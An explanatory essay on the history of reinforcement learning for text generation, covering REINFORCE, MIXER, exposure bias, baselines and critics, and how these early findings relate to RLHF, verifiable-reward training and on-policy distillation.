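# What reinforcement learning for text generation had found before RLHF, and what became of those findings

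## How reinforcement learning is applied to text, before and after RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For a language model, the actions are words. The model writes something, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model. Most people know the results through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022 as a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the score comes from a second network that has learned to predict human judgements.

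From 2015 onwards, before reinforcement learning was used to train chatbots, researchers applied it to systems for translation, summarization and image captioning, and they recorded many of the problems they ran into. People working on RLHF later met several of the same problems. Sometimes they knew the earlier work, sometimes they seem to have rediscovered the problem, and in a few cases they reached a different answer. This section first explains the methods common to both periods, which are needed to tell these cases apart.

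### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole text y is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write it π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's parameters.

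The score r(x,y) usually arrives only once the text is complete. Training tries to raise its expected value, the average score over everything the model might write:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute that sum. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which already makes 10^40 possible sentences at the short end. The way round it is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It rests on one identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the derivation for general action sequences; for text it comes to this:

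$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The last line is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples can estimate it. It uses only the value of r, not its derivative. The algorithm samples a text, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that text more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. Most implementations first subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the score so that text scoring below the baseline becomes less likely.

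Suppose, as a toy example, that the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the output is a single token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the three logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus the vector of current probabilities. Ranzato and colleagues give the same expression with the sign reversed because they minimize a loss. Suppose the model samples "no" and the step size is 1.

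| | yes | no | maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Change in logit, reward 1, no baseline | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Probability after | 0.283 | 0.564 | 0.153 |
| Change in logit, reward 0.2, baseline 0.6 | +0.20 | −0.28 | +0.08 |
| Probability after | 0.579 | 0.215 | 0.206 |

In a real network, the algorithm passes these changes back to the weights that produced the logits. For a longer text, plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient at every position by the same score, so a bad word in a good sentence is reinforced along with the words around it.

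### Why researchers wanted this in 2015

The ordinary way to train a text generator, both before RLHF and now, is maximum likelihood, which raises the probability the model gives to each next token in human-written text. Researchers judged the trained systems by different measures. For translation they used BLEU, which takes the share of the output's word sequences of each length from one to four that also occur in a human reference translation, averages the four shares geometrically, and penalizes output that is too short. For summarization they used ROUGE, whose common variant ROUGE-2 instead measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also occur in the output.

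Neither score has a usable gradient, because both count matches between discrete words. A tiny change in the parameters normally leaves the generated words and the score unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps. Gradient training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Next-token prediction provides one, but it measures the probability of the exact reference wording instead of counting matches. If a translation swaps two clauses of the reference, most of its short word sequences still match, so BLEU barely falls, while the next-token loss can be large.

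REINFORCE avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the score. Ranzato and colleagues also wanted to address exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a model trained on human-written prefixes must generate from its own. In their headline-writing experiment, the model trained only on next-word prediction scored 8.16 BLEU, the one trained with BLEU as the reward scored 9.32, and the one trained with ROUGE as the reward scored 5.80. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the metric the researchers chose, but the ROUGE-trained model did worse on BLEU than a model trained on neither metric, which is awkward if both are meant to measure headline quality.

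### The RLHF pipeline

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human choices in place of a formula such as BLEU, for tasks where such a formula is a poor measure of what people want. They started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model already trained to predict the next token on a large collection of web pages. The procedure from there had three stages.

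1. The pretrained model writes four continuations of each prompt, and a paid labeler picks the best. The style tasks (positive or vividly descriptive fiction) needed about 5,000 such choices. The largest summarization runs used 60,000.
2. A copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, becomes the reward model. Training treats the chance that the labeler picks text b as $e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$ and raises the probability of the picks that labelers actually made.
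3. Reinforcement learning tunes the language model against the reward model over two million sampled texts, with a charge (the KL penalty) for drifting away from the original. The algorithm is PPO, a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

For summarization, the stages overlapped. The team kept collecting labels on the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, because a reward model trained only on the old policy's text may score the new policy's text inaccurately. The labels were noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

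The recipe has since settled into a slightly different form. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents it as supervised tuning on example answers, then training a reward model on pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning.

The definition of success changed most. On the Reddit posts, GPT-2 after supervised training on reference summaries averaged 11.9 across three ROUGE variants, and the model tuned on 60,000 human labels averaged 11.2, a small loss by the standards of 2015. Yet labelers preferred the tuned model's summary in 97% of comparisons between the two. I would not read this as clear evidence in favor of human judgement, because the same labelers also preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time, and in most cases the model was copying whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues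 suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

The 2025 edition of Lambert's textbook lists three differences between RLHF and standard reinforcement learning: a learned reward model replaces a fixed reward function, the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next, and the reward applies to the whole response. The translation and captioning systems of 2015 already had the last two, so of the three, only the learned reward distinguishes RLHF from those systems.

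### Replacing the reward model with a checker

The reward model is optional for tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a short program can test. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For code, the checker runs unit tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual training loop, which samples several answers to each question, scores each one 1 or 0, and makes the correct ones more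 likely. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. It did not improve the 70-billion-parameter model, which already scored 93.5%. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then made the approach standard for models that reason at length before answering.

RLVR resembles the work of 2015 in that a program computes the reward. But BLEU measures resemblance to one reference text, whereas a checker accepts any route to the right answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that RLVR and RLHF use the same algorithms, and calls the clean distinction between them pedagogical, because current training mixes several kinds of reward.

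### What changed between the two periods

The table compares one early experiment with the first RLHF experiment on a large pretrained language model and with some recent set-ups. The recent figures for length and sampling come from *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which trains on open-ended tasks. Other projects use different values.

| | Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Recent training, 2024–2026 |
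|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Recurrent networks with 128 to 512 hidden units | Transformer with 774 million parameters | 8 to 405 billion parameters in *Tulu 3* |
| Training beforehand | Next-word training on the task's own data, e.g. 153,000 translated sentences | Next-token training on web text | Next-token training on trillions of tokens, then supervised and preference tuning |
| Source of reward | BLEU or ROUGE-2 against a human reference | Reward model trained on human choices | Checker, reward model, or a mixture |
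| Length of output | At most 15 words (headlines, captions) or 25 (translations) | 24 tokens (fiction), up to 75 (summaries) | Up to 8,192 tokens |
| Samples per prompt during reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 per training episode | 16 |
| Evaluation | BLEU and ROUGE | Human comparisons, with ROUGE alongside | Accuracy on checkable problems, win rates from human or model judges |

For checkable problems researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves.

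Of these differences, the starting model probably complicates comparison most. The 2015 translation system was trained on 153,000 sentence pairs, whereas Meta's Llama 3, according to Zeng and colleagues, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens before any tuning. REINFORCE can only reward text that the model samples, so it has little to reinforce when the model seldom produces good text. Lambert notes that several sources say reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. When an early paper reports that the method failed, the cause may therefore have been a weak starting model.

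The number of outputs sampled per prompt also matters, because a high score on a single output may mean either that the answer is good or that the prompt is easy. If the model generates sixteen outputs, the scores of the other fifteen show how well it normally does on that prompt.

### Transferred, rediscovered, overturned

A finding counts here as transferred if later work used it and there is evidence of where it came from, such as a citation at the point of use, a shared author or shared code. Ziegler and colleagues give strong evidence when they write that they follow Jaques and colleagues in adding a KL constraint, because this links a specific design choice to its source. The same paper's citation of Ranzato's experiment is weaker evidence. It appears in a paragraph that lists more than a dozen earlier uses of reinforcement learning on language, so it shows that they knew of the work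 but not that any of its findings influenced theirs.

"Rediscovered" means that later work reached the same finding by the same mechanism, with no such trace. This label is harder to be sure of, because people learn things from talks, colleagues and code without citing them. Textbooks are not much help. The history chapter in Lambert's 2025 edition starts with learning from human preferences in control problems and Atari games and reaches language models in 2019, without naming the translation and summarization experiments in between. Lambert says the chapter deliberately focuses on recent work that led to ChatGPT. A newcomer who learned the field from it would not come across Ranzato's work, which Ziegler's team clearly knew.

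A finding is overturned if later evidence contradicts it. The early researchers may have misread their own experiment, or their finding may hold for small recurrent networks but not for large pretrained models. In the second case, the finding should be judged less harshly because it is still correct within a narrower scope.

Resemblance between two findings is not enough to justify any of these labels. In early RLHF systems, for example, responses grew longer as a side effect of training on human preferences, for marginal gains in preference rankings. Responses also grow longer when reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, but Lambert reports that the extra length there is strongly correlated with better performance, so the second finding does not repeat the first. Even when the mechanism is the same, the later researchers may not have got it from the earlier ones. Ranzato's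 paper and Lambert's textbook both take REINFORCE from Williams, so anything that follows from the 1992 algorithm could appear in both lines of work without passing from one to the other.

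## Exposure bias: the MIXER experiment and its later history

Ranzato and colleagues designed their 2015 training method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), partly to remove exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model trains on prefixes written by humans but continues its own when it generates text. They expected mistakes to accumulate, because one bad word would leave the model with a prefix unlike its training data and make another bad word more likely.

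This argument often comes with a calculation. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. A 20-token output then contains no errors with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. For 1,000 tokens the probability is $0.99^{1000}$, about 1 in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model that has gone off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on course levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. That is probably good enough for an essay, but not for a proof in which every line must be correct.

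The calculation does not include exposure bias, which is the additional claim that the error rate rises after a mistake. A model trained entirely on its own prefixes that still erred 1% of the time would follow the same curve.

### The same problem in imitation learning

That claim comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert. An expert driver seldom leaves the road, so the program sees few examples of how to return to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a program that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can, in the worst case, make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if mistakes were independent. The T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead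 to mistakes at every later step.

Ross and colleagues also quote a formula by Kääriäinen for one such problem, a chain in which a wrong output makes the following outputs wrong until a second error cancels the first. With ε at 1%, the formula gives 1.9 expected mistakes in 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. Over 1,000 steps, it gives about 475 instead of 10.

The remedy is to train the program on the situations its own decisions lead to. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) did this for problems such as labeling the parts of speech in a sentence, with an algorithm called SEARN. SEARN starts with a policy that reads off the correct labels. It runs the current policy over the training data and estimates, for each decision, how much error each alternative would lead to if the policy made the remaining decisions. It then trains a new classifier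 on those estimates, mixes it into the policy, and repeats the cycle until the policy no longer depends on the labels.

DAgger, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, is simpler. The program acts, the expert labels each situation it encountered with the right action, and the program retrains on all the examples so far. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from the program's mistakes within a few steps.

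Both algorithms require working out the right action in any situation, which Ranzato and colleagues note is generally intractable for text. For example, there is no practical way to compute the best next word after half of a bad translation. The text generation methods of 2015 differ mainly in what they use in place of the right action.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the easiest substitute available, the human-written sentence itself. At each position during training, the model receives either the true previous word or a word from its own predictions, chosen at random. The target is always the next word of the human sentence. Early in training the model nearly always receives the true word, and the share of its own words then rises on a fixed schedule.

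On image captioning, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team used the method in its winning entry to the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Training only on the model's own words, with no schedule, gave a BLEU of 11.2. In a control run, Bengio and colleagues replaced the model's own words with random vocabulary words and still reached 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from noise of any kind.

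The weakness is that the target no longer fits the prefix. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", so the target for the next word is "walk" again. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this is a flaw in the objective, which more data would not fix.

A toy version of the proof uses a language with only two texts, "good morning" and "bad luck", each making up half of the training data. If the model always receives its own first word during training, that word has no connection with the target second word, which is "morning" half the time and "luck" half the time. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half after either first word, so a quarter of its output is "bad morning". If a fair coin decides whether the model receives its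 own first word or the true one, the probability of "luck" after "bad" is 75%, when it should be 100%. Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling had won the captioning challenge because training stopped before it reached this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a rival method, accepted the objection.

Huszár also doubted that the prefixes were to blame. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something people write, and only lightly for giving some probability to things people never write. A model that cannot fit the data exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes produce nonsense. On this account, the way to fix the problem is to change the training objective.

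### MIXER step by step

Ranzato and colleagues used a score in place of the missing expert. REINFORCE needs only the BLEU of the finished sentence, so nobody has to know the best next word after a bad partial translation. Their translation experiment used sentences of up to 25 words, and training went as follows.

1. The model trains by maximum likelihood for 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, the first 22 words still come from the human translation and keep the likelihood loss. The model writes the last three words itself. BLEU scores the result, and REINFORCE, with a learned baseline, updates the model's choices at those three positions.
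3. The boundary moves three words towards the beginning for another five passes, then three more, until the model writes the whole sentence. This takes about 40 passes.

For headlines and captions, 20 passes of likelihood training came first and the boundary moved two words at a time.

The initial likelihood training was essential. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start, and mixing the two losses without the gradual schedule did not help it start learning either, because a random model almost never samples anything worth reinforcing. It is in effect choosing among about 10,000 words at each step, while a good likelihood-trained model is choosing among about 50. Over a ten-word headline, likelihood training therefore makes the human reference about $10^{23}$ times more probable.

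SEARN also requires a good initial policy, and Ranzato's team credits both SEARN and DAgger. Later researchers kept the pretrained start. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, write that all their reinforcement learning methods would fail if trained from scratch, because a random policy never samples a translation with a non-zero reward. But they dropped MIXER's gradual schedule and went straight from likelihood training to rewards on whole sentences, as did Ziegler's team. A pretrained language model was the obvious starting point by then, so its use in RLHF is poor evidence that anyone learned this from MIXER.

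### Two changes at once

The table gives the 2015 test scores when each model picks its most probable word at every step. Ranzato and colleagues also tried "blended inputs", a method that gives the model a weighted mix of its most probable words as the next input.

| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | Blended inputs | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
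| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks. On two of them, it also beat a likelihood-trained model that used beam search, a slower procedure that extends several partial sentences at once and picks the best.

However, MIXER differs from maximum likelihood in two ways. It trains on the model's own prefixes, and it optimizes BLEU or ROUGE instead of next-word prediction. Scheduled sampling and blended inputs change the prefixes but keep next-word prediction. Scheduled sampling achieved 80% of MIXER's gain in translation and about a quarter of it in captioning, but in summarization it scored below maximum likelihood. Blended inputs gained almost nothing over maximum likelihood in translation and scored below it on the other two tasks. Training on the model's own prefixes was therefore not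 reliably useful by itself, although the misaligned targets could have hidden a real benefit.

In the headline experiment, MIXER trained on BLEU scored 15.1 on ROUGE-2, well above the likelihood model, but MIXER trained on ROUGE scored below the likelihood model on BLEU. Both versions had trained on their own prefixes in the same way. If removing exposure bias made headlines better in general, both should have beaten the likelihood model on both metrics. In summarization, at least, the choice of objective probably mattered more than training on the model's own prefixes.

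### Attempts to isolate the effect

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested directly whether a model writes worse after its own prefixes than after human ones, as it should if exposure bias is a problem. They had begun to doubt that it was, partly because text GANs, which avoid training on human prefixes, had done no better than maximum likelihood. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it a short prompt and then a prefix of 20 to 60 words, either from the real article or from the model, and compared the 20 words it wrote next.

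The human prefix improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the gap did not widen with longer prefixes. Paid raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave 3.74 after a human prefix of 20 words and 3.72 after the model's own. At 60 words the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered BLEU by 6% to 10%, but the damage faded instead of accumulating as the model went on writing, which He and colleagues called self-recovery.

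The result is convincing for short stretches of open-ended text, where almost any fluent continuation is acceptable, but it is weak evidence about tasks with a right answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix completely would pass the test.

Translation is a stricter test, because a fluent sentence can still be wrong. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) used minimum risk training (MRT), which samples a few translations per sentence (four here) and shifts probability towards the better ones. On the same German–English task and data split that Ranzato's team had used, MRT raised BLEU only from 34.7 to 35.2. The likelihood-trained baseline's score had nearly doubled since 2015, which seems to have left little room for improvement.

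The results were different when Wang and Sennrich trained on medical text and tested on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. For example, the German for "We found him" came out as "Do not pass it". MRT cut the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% in one set-up and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical text, the likelihood-trained models hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time.

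MRT changes the objective as well as the prefixes, so these figures have the same confound as MIXER's. Wang and Sennrich got better evidence by comparing the probabilities that the likelihood-trained model gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the probabilities would not steer the model back after a wrong start. MRT widened the gap between the two sentences. This fits exposure bias, which is expected to make a model rely too much on its prefix and too little on the source.

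Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, returned to imitation learning. They showed that maximum likelihood training is equivalent to behavior cloning, the plain copying of an expert, so that the bounds of Tε and T²ε apply to text. They then had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, with a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as the expert. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The excess over simple linear growth depended on how they picked the words:

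| Way of picking words | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% |
| Most probable word each time | 61% |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% |
| Sampling from a flattened distribution | 25% |

This explains part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who used ordinary sampling and much shorter texts. GPT-2 tends to fall into loops when it always picks the most probable word, and a loop is an extreme case of a bad prefix producing more bad text. The measurement is less secure than the theory. The expert was also a GPT-2 trained only on human text, so the mismatch under study also affects its estimates for looping text. The model's own prefixes may not be the only reason the error grows. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured GPT-2's error in estimating the probability of test sentences, which the model had not generated, and that error also grew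 faster with length than the average error per token would predict.

### The argument returns for large language models

By this point the evidence suggested that exposure bias had a small effect on familiar inputs and a larger one on unfamiliar inputs or in long, repetitive output. The best-known version of the argument since then is much bolder. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called language models that write token by token "doomed". On his slide, he gave the probability that an answer of length n is correct as (1−e)ⁿ and wrote that this is not fixable without a major redesign. He said again in September 2025 that such models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

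This is the calculation with independent errors, so training on the model's own prefixes would help only by making e smaller. The slide cites a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues for support, and none of the exposure bias literature. Still, the two arguments may well have a common origin. Miranda finds an early form of LeCun's argument in a 2006 tutorial he wrote with several colleagues, including Ranzato and Chopra, the MIXER paper's first two authors.

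The replies dispute the assumptions behind LeCun's formula. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) observes that multi-page outputs now hold together, which a constant error rate of 1% per token would rule out. It proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that a model that reasons in writing can produce a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. He's team had also found recovery, but their model drifted back to ordinary prose without correcting anything. LeCun's formula fails as a description of current models because errors are neither evenly spread nor permanent.

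Errors still compound, however. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long runs of the same simple operation and found that accuracy drops sharply somewhere between 10 and 300 items, far below the models' context limits, because errors accumulate faster than linearly. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models get the last digit of an answer right more often when the earlier digits in the prefix are correct. It suggests that a model given a wrong prefix may continue it as a wrong answer would continue. This is close to exposure bias in the strict sense, but the paper cites LeCun and Dziri for the background. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the same compounding, but still calls it exposure bias and cites earlier work for the term.

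### On-policy distillation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a translation model that they adapted from news to transcribed talks. The model started at 20.35 BLEU. MRT, with BLEU as the reward, raised it to 27.08, while fine-tuning on the reference translations raised it to 29.38. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning gives the model the correct word at every position, while the reward gives it only one number per sentence. Any benefit MRT gained from training on the model's own prefixes did not make up for this loss of information.

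On-policy distillation combines the model's own prefixes with feedback at every position. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) have the student write an answer and then run the teacher over it. At each position, the teacher computes probabilities for every possible next token given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher is the expert that DAgger needs and that Ranzato's team did not have in 2015. It can supply a sensible next word after any prefix, even a bad one, which avoids the misaligned targets of scheduled sampling.

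The teacher in the experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

This comes closer than the earlier experiments to separating the effect of the prefixes from that of the objective. In summarization and arithmetic, one competing method used the same teacher and loss, and differed only in training on the dataset's answers instead of the student's, so the advantage there can hardly come from a change of objective. Some of it may come from variety, because the student keeps producing new text while the dataset stays fixed.

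Agarwal and colleagues' method also needs a good starting model. They begin with students that have already had supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher can give useful feedback only on text of adequate quality. They compare this to the two stages of RLHF.

They also tested Huszár's other proposal, a loss that penalizes the student for producing what the teacher would not. It often gave better but less varied text, and the best choice of loss depended on the task. Their paper cites Huszár for the mathematics of the losses in between, and presents the method as imitation learning with an interactive expert, citing Ross and colleagues. This finding transferred by the standard of the previous section, but it came more directly from robotics and game-playing than from MIXER.

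## Baselines, critics and rewards for unfinished text

A model trained by reinforcement learning usually gets only one reward for the finished text, unless a teacher scores each token, as in on-policy distillation. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline to compare that reward with and a way to tell which tokens contributed to it.

### What a baseline does

The comparison comes from subtracting a baseline from the reward. For example, suppose a model can write only two texts, each with probability one half, and receives a reward of 11 for one and 10 for the other. The true gradient for the better text's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (11 − 10), or 0.25. REINFORCE estimates this gradient from a sample, and the estimate is +5.5 if the model writes the better text and −5.0 if it writes the other. These average out to 0.25, but each is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and half the time the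 update goes in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give 0.25.

The subtraction does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

This holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled text. An inaccurate baseline makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them.

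### From a learned regressor to the model's own best guess

MIXER's baseline was a linear regressor that predicted the final reward from the network's hidden state at each position. Ranzato and colleagues trained it to minimize its squared error, but did not backpropagate this error into the main network, to avoid feedback loops. They were not satisfied with the result, and wrote that poor estimates of the average reward can slow convergence.

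*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) removed the regressor. Its model generates two captions for each image, one by sampling and one by taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in use. The second caption's score is the baseline for the first, so training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the one the model would currently produce. Computing this baseline takes one more pass through the network.

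Rennie and colleagues measured the effect with CIDEr, a captioning metric that counts word sequences shared with human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. The starting model scored about 98. Over four runs, plain REINFORCE reached 110.4, REINFORCE with a learned baseline 113.2, and self-critical training 113.8. Plain REINFORCE thus accounted for most of the improvement, and scores with the two baselines differed by only 0.6 points. They also found that they could drop MIXER's gradual schedule on this task without hurting performance.

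The most probable caption usually scores higher than a typical sample, so it is not an ideal baseline. In the first pass through the data, most samples scored well below it, and self-critical training had much noisier gradients than training with the learned baseline. Later, self-critical training had the less noisy gradients.

### The other samples as a baseline

Sampling several outputs per input provides another reference point. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, compared each sample with the average of the others. For k samples with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the baseline for sample i is

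$$b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Leaving out the sample's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that sample, as the proof above requires. The extra samples add little compute in models that encode the input separately, because the encoder runs only once. Kool and colleagues tested the method on the traveling salesman problem, where a network reads a list of 20 points and outputs the order in which to visit them. Training needed less data to reach the same performance.

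Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, applied the same baseline to image captioning. He sampled five captions per image for both methods. The original method used the score of the most probable caption as the baseline, and he replaced it with the average score of the other four samples. CIDEr rose on all four architectures he tried, by 0.8 points on the weakest and by 3.0 on a transformer, from 126.6 to 129.6, and the variance of the gradient fell. But with longer training and larger batches, the average gain over five runs of one architecture was only 0.6 points. With a single extra sample as the baseline, CIDEr was 122.1, slightly below the original method's 122.7, because one sample is a very noisy estimate of an average.

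Both papers use a formula that Luo credits to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende on variational inference. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) credit the same paper in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*.

### PPO's critic and the case against it

RLHF researchers went back to a learned baseline. PPO, the algorithm Ziegler's team used in 2019, trains a second network called the critic to predict, after each token, how much reward is still to come. The critic is usually about as large as the language model, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematical model. It is also hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the last token while the critic has to be accurate at every one.

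MIXER used a predicted score only as a baseline, which it subtracted from the score the text actually received. PPO can also replace part of the actual score with its critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. The credit for a token then depends partly on how far the prediction rose after the model wrote it. Predictions fluctuate less than the outcomes of single samples, so variance falls, but any error in the critic biases the gradient. A setting called λ controls the balance, from λ = 1, where the algorithm uses the actual outcome and only subtracts the critic's prediction, to λ = 0, where it relies on the critic's next prediction.

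In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues tested whether language models need PPO's components. They first used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in λ. They then tested clipping, which removes PPO's incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the text was sampled. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time in all their experiments, and removing it did no harm and may have helped slightly.

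They then compared whole algorithms on the dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") uses the baseline of Kool and colleagues, whom they cite. "REINFORCE" in the table treats the entire response as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards. "Vanilla policy gradient" treats each token as an action and subtracts a learned baseline. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the model's output to a reference text.

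| Method | Summaries (Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama, 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues state that vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, although the smallest gap in their table is 2.8 points. They also conclude that modeling partial completions is unnecessary, because REINFORCE, which ignores the token-by-token structure, did at least as well as vanilla policy gradient in every column.

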